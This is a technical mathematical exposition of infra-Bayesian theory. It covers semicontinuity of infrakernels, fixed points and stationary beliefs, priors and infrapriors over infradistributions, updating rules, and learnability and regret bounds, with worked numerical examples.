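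A closed graph alone is not enough. On the natural numbers, let K(1/n) be the point mass at n and K(0) the point mass at 0. The point masses at n have no convergent subsequence, so the graph is closed. But a bet that pays 1 at 0 and nothing elsewhere is worth 0 under every K(1/n) and 1 under K(0).

Lower semicontinuity, on the other hand, already implies that the almost-supports exist. The completeness proof for the 2022 distance used a large loss outside a compact set to show that later terms have little mass there. That step needs only a lower bound on the expectation of one bet, which lower semicontinuity provides. The restriction to K(x)(0) ≤ b* is still necessary. If K(1/n)(f) = f(n) + n and K(0)(f) = f(0), then K is lower semicontinuous because the expectations at 1/n tend to infinity. However, only finitely many K(1/n) can share an almost-support.

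### Worst states and best policies

A lower semicontinuous function has a minimum on every non-empty compact set. If states xₙ in the set have values K(xₙ)(f) that approach the infimum, some subsequence converges to a state x in the set. By lower semicontinuity, K(x)(f) is at most the limit of these values, so x attains the infimum. So if we know only that the state lies in a compact set C, some state in C gives the bet f its lowest value.

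An agent that chooses a policy wants a maximum instead. For this the same argument needs upper semicontinuity, lim sup K(xₙ)(f) ≤ K(x)(f). Lower semicontinuity does not help, as the following family of coin beliefs shows. For each p in [0, 1], let

- K(p) contain only the coin that lands heads with probability 1 − p, if p > 0;
- K(0) contain every coin.

As p tends to 0, the coin in K(p) approaches certainty of heads, which belongs to K(0), so the graph of K is closed. A bet that pays 1 on heads has value 1 − p for p > 0 and 0 at p = 0, so the supremum of its value over p is 1, but no p attains it.

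We can read p as the probability that an inspector stops a production run to check it. If a stopped run fails and any positive chance of inspection deters the operator from sabotage, the run succeeds with probability 1 − p whenever p > 0. Without inspections, the operator may do anything, so the success probability could be any number from 0 to 1. Inspecting with probability 0.01 guarantees a success probability of 0.99, and inspecting with probability 0.001 guarantees 0.999, but never inspecting guarantees nothing. If K(0) contained only the distribution that gives heads with certainty, K would be continuous and p = 0 would be the best policy.

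Gelb (2025), in *Proof Section to an Introduction to Credal Sets*, proves that the worst-case value varies continuously with the policy for crisp beliefs, and the proof uses a separate property for each half. Gelb takes the worst case to be the largest expectation, as for a loss. In terms of payoffs, the argument is as follows:

- Lower semicontinuity holds because limits of members of K(xₙ) belong to K(x), and compactness provides a convergent subsequence of worst cases.
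- Upper semicontinuity holds because every member of K(x) is a limit of members of K(xₙ). Choose the worst member of K(x) for the bet. The nearby members of K(xₙ) give the bet almost the same value, so K(xₙ)(f) cannot stay above K(x)(f).

The second property fails in the inspection example because K(0) contains the coin that always lands tails, but for small p > 0, K(p) contains no coin near it. A closed graph is therefore not enough to guarantee that an optimal policy exists.

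### Infinitely many steps

Even when every single step is continuous, infinitely many steps together may be only lower semicontinuous. Consider a game with payoffs between 0 and 1 and a state x in [0, 1] that never changes. At each step, the game ends with probability x and pays 1. A single step is the infrakernel

K(x)(f) = (1 − x)f(x) + x,

which has mass 1 − x and offset x. If the player receives nothing after n steps without an ending, the value of the game is 1 − (1 − x)ⁿ. This is continuous in x, but as n grows it tends to 1 for every x > 0 and stays at 0 for x = 0.

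*Proofs Theorem 1* shows that lower semicontinuity, at least, always survives, provided that every step meets these conditions:

- K(x)(f) is lower semicontinuous in x.
- Each K(x) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1.
- The values of K on each compact set share almost-supports.
- K(x)(c) ≥ c for every constant c. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, K(x)(1) must also equal 1.

To evaluate a bet on an infinite history, the proof cuts the history off after n steps, assumes the worst continuation within some compact set of continuations, and lets n grow. The limit exists, though it may be infinite, and does not depend on the choice of compact sets. Since constants never lose value, the compact sets can be chosen so that later values never fall more than ε below the value at any earlier stage n. The limit is therefore at least the value at each finite stage minus ε, so it is also lower semicontinuous.

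The proof must also handle inner functions that are not continuous, since an inframeasure is defined only for continuous functions. The proof defines the expectation of a lower semicontinuous function as the supremum of the expectations of the continuous functions below it.

In December 2020 Appel had instead required K(x)(c) = c for every constant c. Under this requirement, infinitely many steps also form an infrakernel, with full continuity. The game violates the requirement because K(x)(0) = x.

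### Stationary beliefs

If X and Y are the same space, we can apply an infrakernel repeatedly. From a belief h about the current state, one step produces the belief K∗(h) about the next state, where

K∗(h)(f) = h(x ↦ K(x)(f)).

Appel's fixed-point theorem applies when the crisp beliefs K(x) and K(x′) are always at most c·d(x, x′) apart, for a constant c < 1 and a complete metric d with distances of at most 1. Applying K∗ repeatedly to any crisp belief then converges to the only crisp S with K∗(S) = S. The machine with the limit [1/3, 4/7] was an example.

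Appel's proof compares sets of distributions. It pairs the probability in two starting distributions by a transport plan, chooses nearby members of K(x) and K(x′) for each pair of states, and uses a selection theorem to make these choices fit together. Expectation functionals give a shorter proof. Let D be the distance between crisp beliefs h and h′, and let f be a KR test function. The function g(x) = K(x)(f) has Lipschitz constant at most c, because K(x) and K(x′) are at most c·d(x, x′) apart. If c > 0, then g/c is 1-Lipschitz, and its values differ by at most 1, so subtracting a suitable constant turns it into a KR test function. Crisp expectations respect both operations, which gives

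|h(g) − h′(g)| ≤ cD.

If c = 0, g is constant and the two expectations are equal. So K∗ multiplies every distance between crisp beliefs by at most c. Because the crisp infradistributions form a complete space, Banach's fixed-point theorem gives the result. After n steps, the distance to S is at most cⁿ times the initial distance.

For example, suppose a server is either idle or busy. An idle server is busy an hour later with a probability in [0.5, 0.8], and a busy one with a probability in [0.1, 0.3]. If the two states are at distance 1, the Hausdorff distance between these intervals is max(0.5 − 0.1, 0.8 − 0.3) = 0.5, so c = 0.5.

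Let [a, b] be the current belief about the probability of "busy". A bet that pays 1 if the server is busy an hour later is worth 0.5 from the idle state and 0.1 from the busy state. Its worst-case expectation, 0.5 − 0.4b, is the new lower endpoint. The new upper endpoint is 0.8 − 0.5a.

| Hour | Starting idle | Starting busy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | [0, 0] | [1, 1] |
| 1 | [0.5, 0.8] | [0.1, 0.3] |
| 2 | [0.18, 0.55] | [0.38, 0.75] |
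| 3 | [0.28, 0.71] | [0.2, 0.61] |
| 4 | [0.216, 0.66] | [0.256, 0.7] |
| Limit | [0.225, 0.6875] | [0.225, 0.6875] |

The stationary belief is wider than the range of stationary probabilities for ordinary Markov chains with these transitions. If the probability of being busy next hour is fixed at s from idle and t from busy, the long-run probability of "busy" is s/(1 + s − t), which ranges from about 0.357 to about 0.533. The infrakernel allows the transition probabilities to change every hour. If they alternate between the lowest pair, 0.5 and 0.1, and the highest pair, 0.8 and 0.3, the probability of "busy" alternates between 0.225 and 0.6875 in the long run. For the machine, the two ranges coincide because a higher probability of "on" now always raises the probability of "on" later.

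The condition c < 1 rules out rigid cycles. If a machine switches state every hour without fail, the two beliefs K(x) are at distance 1. A machine that starts "off" then alternates forever, and every interval [a, 1 − a] with a ≤ ½ is stationary.

The theorem also applies when there are infinitely many states. Suppose each month a technician replaces a component with a probability in [0.3, 0.5], and otherwise its age increases by one month. Any two different ages are at distance 1. From any two ages, the component can return to age 0 with the same probability, which is at least 0.3, so c = 0.7. In the stationary belief, the probability that the component is at least k months old lies between 0.5ᵏ and 0.7ᵏ.

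The theorem includes Banach's theorem as a special case only for bounded spaces. Appel states that it includes Banach's theorem and notes that one can always replace a metric by one with distances of at most 1 without changing the topology, but this replacement can destroy the contraction. For example, the map x ↦ x/2 on the real line halves ordinary distances. If we cap distances at 1, the points 0 and 4 are at distance 1, and so are their images 0 and 2. No other bounded metric makes this map a contraction, because a contraction would reduce the line's diameter, while this map sends the line onto itself.

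Machine learning researchers also study fixed points of sets of distributions, because many learning algorithms repeatedly update a representation of uncertainty. *When Do Credal Sets Stabilize?* (Caprio, Chau and Muandet, 2025) gives fixed-point theorems for such updates on credal sets, which are closed convex sets of probability distributions.

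## Priors over infradistributions

A prior over infradistributions gives a weight to each of an agent's hypotheses. Suppose one hypothesis puts a coin's probability of heads in [0.2, 0.5], another puts it in [0.6, 0.9], and each has weight ½. A bet on heads is worth 0.2 under the first and 0.6 under the second, so its value under the prior is 0.4. A bet on tails is worth 0.5 and 0.1, so its value is 0.3. For a single toss, this prior is equivalent to the interval [0.4, 0.7].

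### Countable priors

For a list of hypotheses h₁, h₂, … with weights ζᵢ that add up to 1, the mixture is the functional

f ↦ ζ₁h₁(f) + ζ₂h₂(f) + ….

Appel also describes the mixture as the set of all averages formed by taking one point from each Hᵢ with weight ζᵢ. For the coin, the averages of a bias in [0.2, 0.5] and a bias in [0.6, 0.9] fill the interval [0.4, 0.7]. The worst case is taken over the candidates within each hypothesis, while the weights stay fixed. If it were also taken over the choice of hypothesis, the interval would widen to [0.2, 0.9].

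Appel proved in the August 2020 setting that the set of averages is closed even with infinitely many hypotheses. Suppose a sequence of averages converges, and let b bound their offsets. Offsets are never negative, so the point chosen from Hᵢ has offset at most b/ζᵢ. A similar bound holds for its mass. For each i, the points chosen from Hᵢ therefore stay in a compact set, and a diagonal argument gives a subsequence along which they converge for every i. The average of their limits may have less mass or offset than the limit of the averages, because some of either can move to hypotheses of ever smaller weight along the sequence. Upper completion allows the missing amount to be added back, so the limit of the averages is still in the set.

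### The condition on Lipschitz constants

Under the December 2020 definition, each hypothesis has a finite Lipschitz constant λᵢ, but the constants may grow with i. Appel requires the weighted sum ζ₁λ₁ + ζ₂λ₂ + … to be finite. The mixture's Lipschitz constant is then at most this sum.

The mixture also has compact almost-supports under this condition. Given ε > 0, there is an n such that the hypotheses after the nth contribute less than ε/2 to the sum. Let C be the union of compact almost-supports with tolerance ε/2, one for each of the first n hypotheses. C is compact because it is a finite union of compact sets. If f and g agree on C, the first n hypotheses together contribute at most (ε/2)‖f − g‖ to the difference between the mixture's expectations of f and g, and the remaining hypotheses together also contribute at most (ε/2)‖f − g‖.

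To see what the condition excludes, recall the coin belief with two candidates, the fair coin and a measure that puts mass 2 on heads and 0 on tails. For i = 1, 2, 3, …, let hypothesis i be the same belief with mass λᵢ in place of 2, and give it weight 2⁻ⁱ. Hypothesis i has Lipschitz constant λᵢ.

If λᵢ = 1.5ⁱ, the weighted sum is ¾ + (¾)² + (¾)³ + … = 3. A guaranteed loss of 1 has expectation −1.5ⁱ under hypothesis i and −3 under the mixture, so the mixture's Lipschitz constant is exactly 3.

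If λᵢ = 2ⁱ, every term of the sum is 1, so the sum diverges, and a guaranteed loss of any size has expectation −∞. In terms of sets, we can choose the heavy candidate from each of the first n hypotheses and the fair coin from the rest. Their average has mass n + 2⁻ⁿ, so the masses in the mixture are unbounded.

If payoffs must lie between 0 and 1, the series defining the same mixture always converges, because monotonicity and normalization keep every hᵢ(f) between 0 and 1. The mixture is also uniformly continuous. For any ε > 0, we can choose finitely many hypotheses so that the rest have total weight below ε/2. The rest can then change the expectation by at most ε/2, and the chosen hypotheses are each uniformly continuous. The mixture is therefore an infradistribution in the August 2020 sense.

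However, it has no finite Lipschitz constant. A bet that pays 1 on tails and s on heads has expectation 0 when s = 0 and s(k + s) when s = 2⁻ᵏ. Raising the payoff on heads from 0 to 2⁻¹⁰ therefore raises the expectation by slightly more than ten times that amount, and this factor grows without limit as s shrinks.

The 2022 definition removes the condition altogether. It limits every λᵢ to 1, so the weighted sum is at most 1 for any weights.

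### Priors over a continuum of hypotheses

For an uncountable family, such as the intervals [a, a + 0.3] with a between 0 and 0.7, a prior is a probability measure ζ on the space of infradistributions. The value of a bet is

h_ζ(f) = ∫ h(f) dζ(h).

Under the 2022 definition, if ζ is any probability measure on the normalized infradistributions over a Polish space X, then h_ζ is also a normalized infradistribution over X. This follows from theorems in earlier sections, chiefly the 2022 compactness criterion and the Polishness of the space of inframeasures.

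For each f, the map h ↦ h(f) is continuous in the I-topology and takes values between −‖f‖ and ‖f‖, so the integral exists. Every h is monotone, concave, normalized and 1-Lipschitz, and averaging preserves each of these properties.

It remains to prove strict continuity, and a compact almost-support is enough for this. The equations h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1 define a closed subset of the space of inframeasures, so the normalized infradistributions also form a Polish space. Every probability measure on a Polish space is tight, so for any ε > 0 and any bound B > 0 there is a compact set 𝒦 of infradistributions whose complement has ζ-measure less than ε/(4B).

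By the compactness criterion, the members of 𝒦 share an almost-support C ⊆ X for tolerance ε/2 and bound B. Let f and g be bounded by B and agree on C. Each h in 𝒦 satisfies |h(f) − h(g)| ≤ ε/2. Every other h is 1-Lipschitz, so its two expectations differ by at most ‖f − g‖ ≤ 2B. Hence

|h_ζ(f) − h_ζ(g)| ≤ ε/2 + 2B · ε/(4B) = ε.

So C is an almost-support for h_ζ, and h_ζ is strictly continuous.

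For the intervals [a, a + 0.3], let a be uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.7. Under the hypothesis [a, a + 0.3], a bet on heads has value a, which averages 0.35. A bet on tails has value 0.7 − a, which also averages 0.35. For one toss, the prior is therefore equivalent to the interval [0.35, 0.65].

For two tosses, the prior contains more information than this interval. Suppose that under hypothesis a, the probability of heads on each toss may be anything in [a, a + 0.3], whatever the other toss shows. A bet on two heads is worth a² under that hypothesis, which averages 0.49/3, or about 0.163, over the prior. If we knew only that each toss has a probability of heads in [0.35, 0.65], the same bet would be worth 0.35² = 0.1225. The bet is worth more under the prior because the same value of a applies to both tosses.

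The mixture also depends continuously on the prior. If priors ζₙ converge weakly to ζ, then h_ζₙ(f) converges to h_ζ(f) for every f, because h ↦ h(f) is bounded and continuous. Pointwise convergence to an inframeasure implies convergence in the I-topology, so the mixtures converge in that topology. We can therefore approximate a prior over a continuum by priors over finite lists of hypotheses. With ten equally weighted hypotheses at a = 0.035, 0.105, …, 0.665, the bet on two heads is worth 0.1629, compared with 0.1633 under the continuous prior.

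### Infrapriors

An agent may be unsure of the weights themselves. In an infraprior, the belief about which hypothesis is correct is an infradistribution instead of a probability distribution. If ζ□ denotes this belief, a bet f has the value

ζ□(h ↦ h(f)).

For the coin with hypotheses [0.2, 0.5] and [0.6, 0.9], suppose the weight w of the second hypothesis can be anything from 0.3 to 0.6. A bet on heads is worth 0.2 + 0.4w, which has a minimum of 0.32 at w = 0.3. A bet on tails is worth 0.5 − 0.4w, which has a minimum of 0.26 at w = 0.6. The infraprior is therefore equivalent to the interval [0.32, 0.74], which is wider than the interval for any fixed w.

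The difference between a prior and an infraprior can change an agent's decisions. Appel discusses an agent choosing between gambling machines while a meteor might be about to hit. Suppose gambling is worth 0.6 without a meteor and 0 with one, while saying goodbye to friends is worth 0.5 without a meteor and 0.1 with one.

| Weight of the meteor hypothesis | Value of gambling | Value of saying goodbye |
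|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Anywhere from 0 to 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Anywhere from 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.1 |

The agent gambles in the first two cases and says goodbye in the third. It switches to saying goodbye when the highest allowed weight of the meteor hypothesis exceeds ½. If the meteor made every option equally bad, that hypothesis would add the same amount to the value of each option under a fixed prior, and the agent could ignore it. Under an infraprior that allows any weight from 0 to 1, every option would be worth no more than its value under the meteor hypothesis, so the agent might have no reason to prefer any of them.

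Infrapriors also work for uncountable families of hypotheses, with ζ□ an infradistribution on the space of normalized infradistributions. To check that f ↦ ζ□(h ↦ h(f)) is an infradistribution on X, let fₙ converge strictly to f. The functions h ↦ h(fₙ) then have a common bound and converge to h ↦ h(f) uniformly on every compact set of infradistributions. If the convergence were not uniform on some compact set, then after passing to a subsequence there would be a convergent sequence hₙ → h in that set with |hₙ(fₙ) − hₙ(f)| bounded away from zero, which is impossible because hₙ(fₙ) and hₙ(f) both tend to h(f). So the functions h ↦ h(fₙ) converge strictly, and since ζ□ is strictly continuous, its values on them converge to its value on h ↦ h(f). The other conditions follow from the monotonicity, concavity, normalization and Lipschitz bound of ζ□ and of each h.

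### Updating a prior

In the update described earlier, L was either 1 or 0 at each outcome. More generally, L can be a likelihood function, where L(x) is the probability of the observation at the point x. As before, g is the payoff if the observation does not occur, and we assume g ≥ 0. For each hypothesis h and each bet f on what follows the observation, let

N_h(f) = h(Lf + (1 − L)g) − h((1 − L)g) and P(h) = N_h(1).

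Appel defines the updated expectation of f as N_h(f)/P(h). For an ordinary probability distribution μ, the terms containing g cancel and leave μ(Lf)/μ(L), which is Bayesian conditioning. For other infradistributions, the result can depend on g. Appel interprets P(h) as the amount at stake after the observation, since it is the difference in value between receiving 1 and receiving 0 in that case.

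Updating a mixture is simple because N_h(f) is linear in h. The updated expectation is

∫ N_h(f) dζ(h) / ∫ P(h) dζ(h).

If P(h) is positive for every hypothesis h, we can write N_h(f) as P(h) times the updated expectation under h. The agent therefore updates each hypothesis separately and multiplies its weight by P(h), as in Bayes' rule. Appel proved this for countable priors in August 2020.

In the example with the uniform prior on a, suppose the first toss lands heads, and let g = 0. Then P(h) = a, so hypotheses with larger a gain weight. The value of a bet that the second toss also lands heads rises from 0.35 to 0.163/0.35, or about 0.467.

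When payoffs lie between 0 and 1, N_h(f) lies between 0 and P(h). If P(h) = 0, meaning that nothing after the observation matters under hypothesis h, then N_h(f) = 0 for every such f, so h cannot affect later decisions.

If payoffs may be negative, such a hypothesis can still matter. Give weight ½ to a fair coin and weight ½ to complete ignorance about the coin's bias, and update on heads with g = 0. Under complete ignorance, P(h) = 0, because the coin might never land heads. But a loss of 1 on heads has expectation −1 under this hypothesis, because the coin might always land heads. After the update, a certain loss of 1 has expectation

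(½ · (−½) + ½ · (−1)) / (½ · ½ + ½ · 0) = −3.

The updated belief has a Lipschitz constant of at least 3, so it satisfies the December 2020 definition but not the 2022 one. Without the division, the update f ↦ h(Lf + (1 − L)g) always satisfies the 2022 definition, which does not require normalization.

### Updating an infraprior

For an infraprior, the terms with g no longer cancel. Write β(h) for h((1 − L)g), the value of the payoff from the alternative. Appel's Proposition 39 gives the updated expectation as

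[ζ□(N_h(f) + β(h)) − ζ□(β(h))] / [ζ□(P(h) + β(h)) − ζ□(β(h))],

where ζ□ evaluates each expression as a function of h. The proof in *LBIT Proofs 6* covers crisp infrapriors over a countable list and assumes that L and g depend only on what happens, not on which hypothesis is correct. If ζ□ is an ordinary prior, its expectations are additive, so β(h) cancels and the previous formula returns.

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.2 under one hypothesis and 0.8 under another, and the prior weight w of the second may be anything from 0.3 to 0.6. If the first toss lands heads, ordinary Bayesian updating gives a probability of heads on the next toss of about 0.579 if w = 0.3 and 0.714 if w = 0.6.

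The value of a bet after updating the infraprior depends on g, the agent's payoff if the first toss lands tails. For a bet on the next toss with payoffs between 0 and 1, updating with g = 0 gives the same value as Bayesian updating from w = 0.3, because the worst case makes heads on the first toss as unlikely as possible. With g = 1, the agent gets the best payoff after tails, so the worst case makes heads as likely as possible, and the value is the same as Bayesian updating from w = 0.6.

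Appel considers g = 1 more sensible for an agent that does not care what would have happened without the observation. With g = 1, the hypotheses that made the observation likely have the most influence. An agent that does care should set g to the payoff it would actually receive without the observation, as in the game with COPY and REVERSE HEADS.

### Continuity of updating

Let L and g be continuous, and suppose hₙ converges to h in the I-topology. Since Lf + (1 − L)g is bounded and continuous, its expectation under hₙ converges to its expectation under h. Therefore N_hₙ(f) tends to N_h(f), and P(hₙ) tends to P(h). If P(h) > 0, the updated expectations converge as well.

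The updated functionals converge in the 2022 distance as well as on each bet. For large n, P(hₙ) is at least P(h)/2, so the updated functionals have Lipschitz constants of at most 2/P(h). The earlier proof that pointwise convergence implies convergence in the 2022 distance still works with this common bound in place of 1. Nearby hypotheses therefore remain close after an update, as long as P is bounded away from zero.

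If P(h) = 0, updating can be discontinuous even for ordinary probability distributions on three outcomes A, B and C. Let μₙ give probability 1 − 1/n to C and the remaining 1/n to A if n is even or to B if n is odd. These distributions converge to certainty of C, but after updating on "not C", they alternate between certainty of A and certainty of B.

This failure comes only from the division. The unnormalized update is continuous at every h, including those with P(h) = 0.

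### Sharp events and continuous likelihoods

A discontinuous likelihood can make even the unnormalized update discontinuous. On the real line, the point masses at 1/n converge to the point mass at 0. The event {0} has probability 0 under every term of this sequence but probability 1 under the limit, so updating on it fails for every term even though it works for the limit.

Updating can be discontinuous even when the denominator is positive. Let μₙ give probability ½ to each of the points 1/n and 2, so that the limit gives probability ½ to each of 0 and 2. The event {0, 2} has probability ½ under every μₙ and probability 1 under the limit. Updating on this event turns every μₙ into the point mass at 2 but leaves the limit unchanged.

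A continuous likelihood avoids this. Suppose an instrument reports "zero" with probability L(x) = max(0, 1 − 100|x|) when the true value is x. For n > 100, the point mass at 1/n assigns the report a probability of 1 − 100/n, which tends to 1 as n grows. The report does not rule out very small nonzero values, so beliefs that were close before the update stay close.

The formula also requires continuity, because an infradistribution assigns expectations only to continuous functions. With f = 1 and g = 0, the function Lf + (1 − L)g is L itself, so L must be continuous. If L is 1 on an event and 0 elsewhere, the event must therefore be clopen (both open and closed). Appel considered allowing all bounded measurable functions, which would permit updates on any measurable event. But the corresponding sets would then have to include finitely additive measures, so Appel kept the restriction to continuous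 functions.

An update with a continuous likelihood L reduces to an update on a clopen event. We attach to each point x a signal that is "yes" with probability L(x) and "no" otherwise. The event that the signal is "yes" is clopen, because the two signal values are isolated points. Updating on this event and then discarding the signal gives Appel's formula for L.

For an agent that observes one symbol at a time from a finite alphabet, the restriction does not rule out any event the agent needs to update on. After t steps, the agent has observed a finite history, and the corresponding event is the set of infinite histories that begin with it. Any history close enough to one in this event shares its first t symbols, so it is also in the event. Likewise, any history close enough to one outside the event is also outside it, so the event is clopen. By contrast, the only clopen subsets of the real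 line are the empty set and the whole line, so an agent that measures a real number can learn from it only through a continuous likelihood.

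## What proofs of learning and regret bounds require

A prior over hypotheses determines which policy an agent should follow. To prove that the agent learns, we must show that this policy eventually does almost as well as the best policy for the hypothesis that holds. Topology helps to show that best policies exist, but it does not guarantee learning, and the known bounds on the speed of learning depend on further assumptions.

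### Worst-case regret

Appel set out the first theory of learning with infradistributions in *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* (2020). At each step, the agent takes one of finitely many actions and receives one of finitely many observations. A hypothesis is a belief function Θ, which maps each policy π to a set of a-measures on infinite histories. Let V(π, Θ, U) be the worst-case expectation of the utility U over that set. The utility is discounted reward,

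U_γ = (1 − γ)(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …),

where rₙ is the reward at step n and lies between 0 and 1. The factor 1 − γ keeps the total between 0 and 1. As γ tends to 1, any fixed number of early steps matters less and less, so the agent can afford to spend them on exploration.

The regret of a policy is the gap between the best guarantee available under the hypothesis and the policy's own guarantee:

R(π, Θ, U) = max over π* of V(π*, Θ, U) − V(π, Θ, U).

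Suppose arm A of a gambling machine pays 1 with a probability in [0.4, 0.9], which may change from round to round, and arm B pays 1 with a probability in [0.5, 0.6]. Arm B gives the best guarantee, 0.5 per round. Always pulling B therefore has regret 0, and always pulling A has regret 0.1, even if A happens to pay in nine rounds out of ten.

A family of hypotheses Θ₁, Θ₂, … is learnable if there are policies π_γ such that R(π_γ, Θᵢ, U_γ) tends to 0 for every i as γ tends to 1. The policy may depend on γ but not on i. An agent that learns the family gets nearly the reward it could have guaranteed by knowing in advance which Θᵢ describes the world. If several Θᵢ describe the world, it gets nearly the best of those guarantees.

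Some compact families are not learnable. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors that lock behind it. Under one hypothesis, the left door leads to reward 1 forever and the right door to reward 0 forever. Under the other, the rewards are swapped. This family has only two members, so it is compact in every topology, but whichever door a policy picks, it has regret close to 1 under one of the hypotheses. Appel calls such irreversible losses traps and describes learnability as a weak condition against them.

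### When an optimal policy exists

The definition of regret presupposes a best policy. Appel obtains one from a compact space of policies and a continuity condition on Θ.

Two policies are close if they first differ at a late step. The space of policies is compact because every sequence of policies has a convergent subsequence. Infinitely many policies in the sequence take the same first action. Among those, infinitely many respond in the same way to every possible first observation, and so on for each later step. A diagonal argument then gives the convergent subsequence. The set of actions must be finite, or at least compact. If an agent can choose any arm n = 1, 2, 3, … and arm n always pays 1 − 1/n, no arm is best.

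Appel requires Θ to be Hausdorff-continuous, which means that if two policies are close, the corresponding sets of a-measures must be close in Hausdorff distance. The condition compares only the a-measures whose mass and offset add up to at most a fixed bound, which is large enough to include the minimal points for all policies.

Without this cut, the condition would fail even for harmless beliefs. The August 2020 version of upper completion adds measures of any size on histories compatible with the given policy. Suppose a nearby policy leads to different histories from step t on, at distance βᵗ for a fixed β < 1. A point with mass M on a history that only the first policy allows is at least Mβᵗ from the nearby policy's set, and M can be arbitrarily large. In the later versions, upper completion only raises offsets, which avoids this problem.

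The condition makes a policy's value continuous in the policy. If U has values in [0, 1] and Lipschitz constant L, and the cut sets for two policies are at distance r, the policies' values differ by at most max(1, L)·r. The result extends to every continuous U because Lipschitz functions approximate U and the masses in the cut sets have a common bound. An optimal policy therefore exists, and the optimal policies form a closed set. This is Appel's Proposition 5, which also allows the utility function to vary continuously with the policy.

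The argument is shorter with the 2022 topology. If Θ is a continuous map from policies to inframeasures with the I-topology, then V(π, Θ, U) is continuous in π for every continuous U, and no cut is necessary.

### Environments that depend on the whole policy

If an environment responds only to the actions the agent has taken, expected discounted reward is automatically continuous in the policy. Two policies that agree before step t produce the same distribution over the first t steps, so their expected discounted rewards differ by at most γᵗ. *Proof Section to an Introduction to Reinforcement Learning*, which covers the case without Knightian uncertainty, first proves convergence for a finite horizon and then extends it with the dominated convergence theorem. The bound γᵗ is the same for all such environments, so it also holds for the worst case over any set of them.

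It also shows how to approximate an optimal policy. With γ = ½, two actions and two observations, a policy for the first four steps makes 15 decisions, one for each possible observation history, so there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 such policies. At least one of them is within 0.0625 of the optimum, whatever the agent does after the fourth step.

Hausdorff-continuity becomes a real restriction when the environment contains a predictor. Appel's example is a repeated form of Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills a box only if it expects the player to take that box and leave a smaller prize behind. If the predictor looks 100 rounds ahead, a change of policy at round 1,000,000 has no effect until shortly before that round, so Hausdorff-continuity holds. If the predictor fills the box only for players who will never take the smaller prize, the same change empties the box in the first round, and the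 condition fails.

This example still has an optimal policy, which is to take the one box forever. Under a different rule there is none. Suppose a predictor pays 1 per round to any player whose policy is to press a button at some time, and nothing to a player who will never press it. Pressing forfeits that round's payment. Pressing once, at round n, is worth 1 − (1 − γ)γⁿ, so waiting one more round is always better. But these policies converge to never pressing, which is worth 0. As with the inspector and the production run, the supremum is 1 and no policy attains it.

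If the predictor pays only when a press will come in the current round or the next 99, the value is continuous again, and the best policy is to press in every hundredth round.

Appel requires a set of policy-dependent environments to have a uniform modulus of continuity. According to *Proofs Section 2 3 Updates Decision Theory*, this means that for each ε there is a single δ such that two policies less than δ apart produce distributions less than ε apart in every environment in the set. Any finite set of continuous environments meets this requirement. The requirement ensures Hausdorff-continuity, but an optimal policy exists without it, because the expected utility in each environment is continuous in the policy. The infimum of these expected utilities is therefore upper semicontinuous, so it attains its maximum on a compact policy space.

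### The countable learning theorem

Appel's Proposition 12 states that if a family of hypotheses is learnable, then the optimal policies for any prior over the family learn it. The proposition does not repeat the condition that the prior must give every hypothesis a positive weight, but the condition is needed because an agent has no reason to do well under a hypothesis of weight 0.

Let the hypotheses Θ₁, Θ₂, … have weights ζᵢ > 0 that add up to 1, and write Rᵢ(π) for the regret of π under Θᵢ with utility U_γ. Let the policies π_γ learn the family, and let π*_γ be optimal for the prior. The proof has three steps:

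- The value of a policy under a mixture is the weighted average of its values under the hypotheses. The average regret Σ ζᵢRᵢ(π) is therefore a constant minus the value of π under the prior, and the policy with the highest value has the lowest average regret. Hence Σ ζᵢRᵢ(π*_γ) ≤ Σ ζᵢRᵢ(π_γ). This step uses the linearity of mixtures.
- For each i, Rᵢ(π_γ) tends to 0 as γ tends to 1, and no regret exceeds 1. By dominated convergence, Σ ζᵢRᵢ(π_γ) tends to 0.
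- Regret is never negative, so each term ζⱼRⱼ(π*_γ) is at most the whole sum Σ ζᵢRᵢ(π*_γ). Therefore Rⱼ(π*_γ) ≤ (1/ζⱼ) · Σ ζᵢRᵢ(π_γ), which tends to 0 for every j.

The original proof carries out the second step directly, by choosing finitely many hypotheses that hold all but ε of the weight and then a γ close enough to 1 for all of them. A mixture of normalized belief functions may not be normalized, because different hypotheses may have different best policies. The proof handles this by rescaling and shifting all values, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

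This theorem uses topology only to obtain a π*_γ that attains the supremum, and the proof can do without this. If π*_γ instead comes within ε_γ of the supremum, and ε_γ tends to 0, the same three steps work with ε_γ added to the average regret.

Linearity is essential. An infraprior that allows any weights on the hypotheses can make all policies equally good. Suppose every policy is worth 0.1 under one hypothesis, while under another a policy is worth 1 if it always uses a certain lever and 0.5 otherwise. Always using the lever has no regret under either hypothesis, so the family is learnable. But every policy has a worst-case value of 0.1, so ignoring the lever is also optimal for the infraprior, even though it has regret 0.5 under the second hypothesis.

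The third step also gives a rate, with a factor of 1/ζⱼ. If the average regret of π_γ is 0.001, a hypothesis with weight 0.01 has regret of at most 0.1 under the optimal policy. For a hypothesis with weight 0.0001, the bound is 10, which is too large to be informative.

With a prior over a continuum, a single hypothesis usually has weight 0. If the average regret is ρ, the argument shows only that the hypotheses with regret above ε have total weight at most ρ/ε. To bound the regret for every hypothesis, we would want nearby hypotheses to have similar regrets. They do for a fixed γ, because U_γ is a KR test function under the earlier metric γᵗ on histories. If two belief functions are at most δ apart for every policy, then each policy's values under them differ by at most δ, and its regrets by at most 2δ. This bound is for a fixed γ, but learning concerns the limit as γ tends to 1.

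### Environments that diverge late

We can delay the consequences of the two doors. For each T, let L_T be the environment in which both doors give reward ½ at every step before T, and from step T on the left door gives reward 1 and the right door gives 0. Let R_T be the same environment with the doors exchanged, and let N be the environment in which both doors give reward ½ forever.

For any policy, the histories in L_T, R_T and N agree before step T. In a metric where histories that first differ at step t are βᵗ apart, the three environments are therefore within βᵀ of one another. Both L_T and R_T converge to N as T grows, so these environments together form a compact set.

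Choosing the wrong door in L_T or R_T costs all the reward from step T on, which is a regret of γᵀ.

| Discount factor γ | T = 100 | T = 1,000 | T = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.366 | 0.00004 | less than 10⁻⁴³ |
| 0.999 | 0.905 | 0.368 | 0.00005 |
| 0.9999 | 0.990 | 0.905 | 0.368 |
| 0.99999 | 0.999 | 0.990 | 0.905 |

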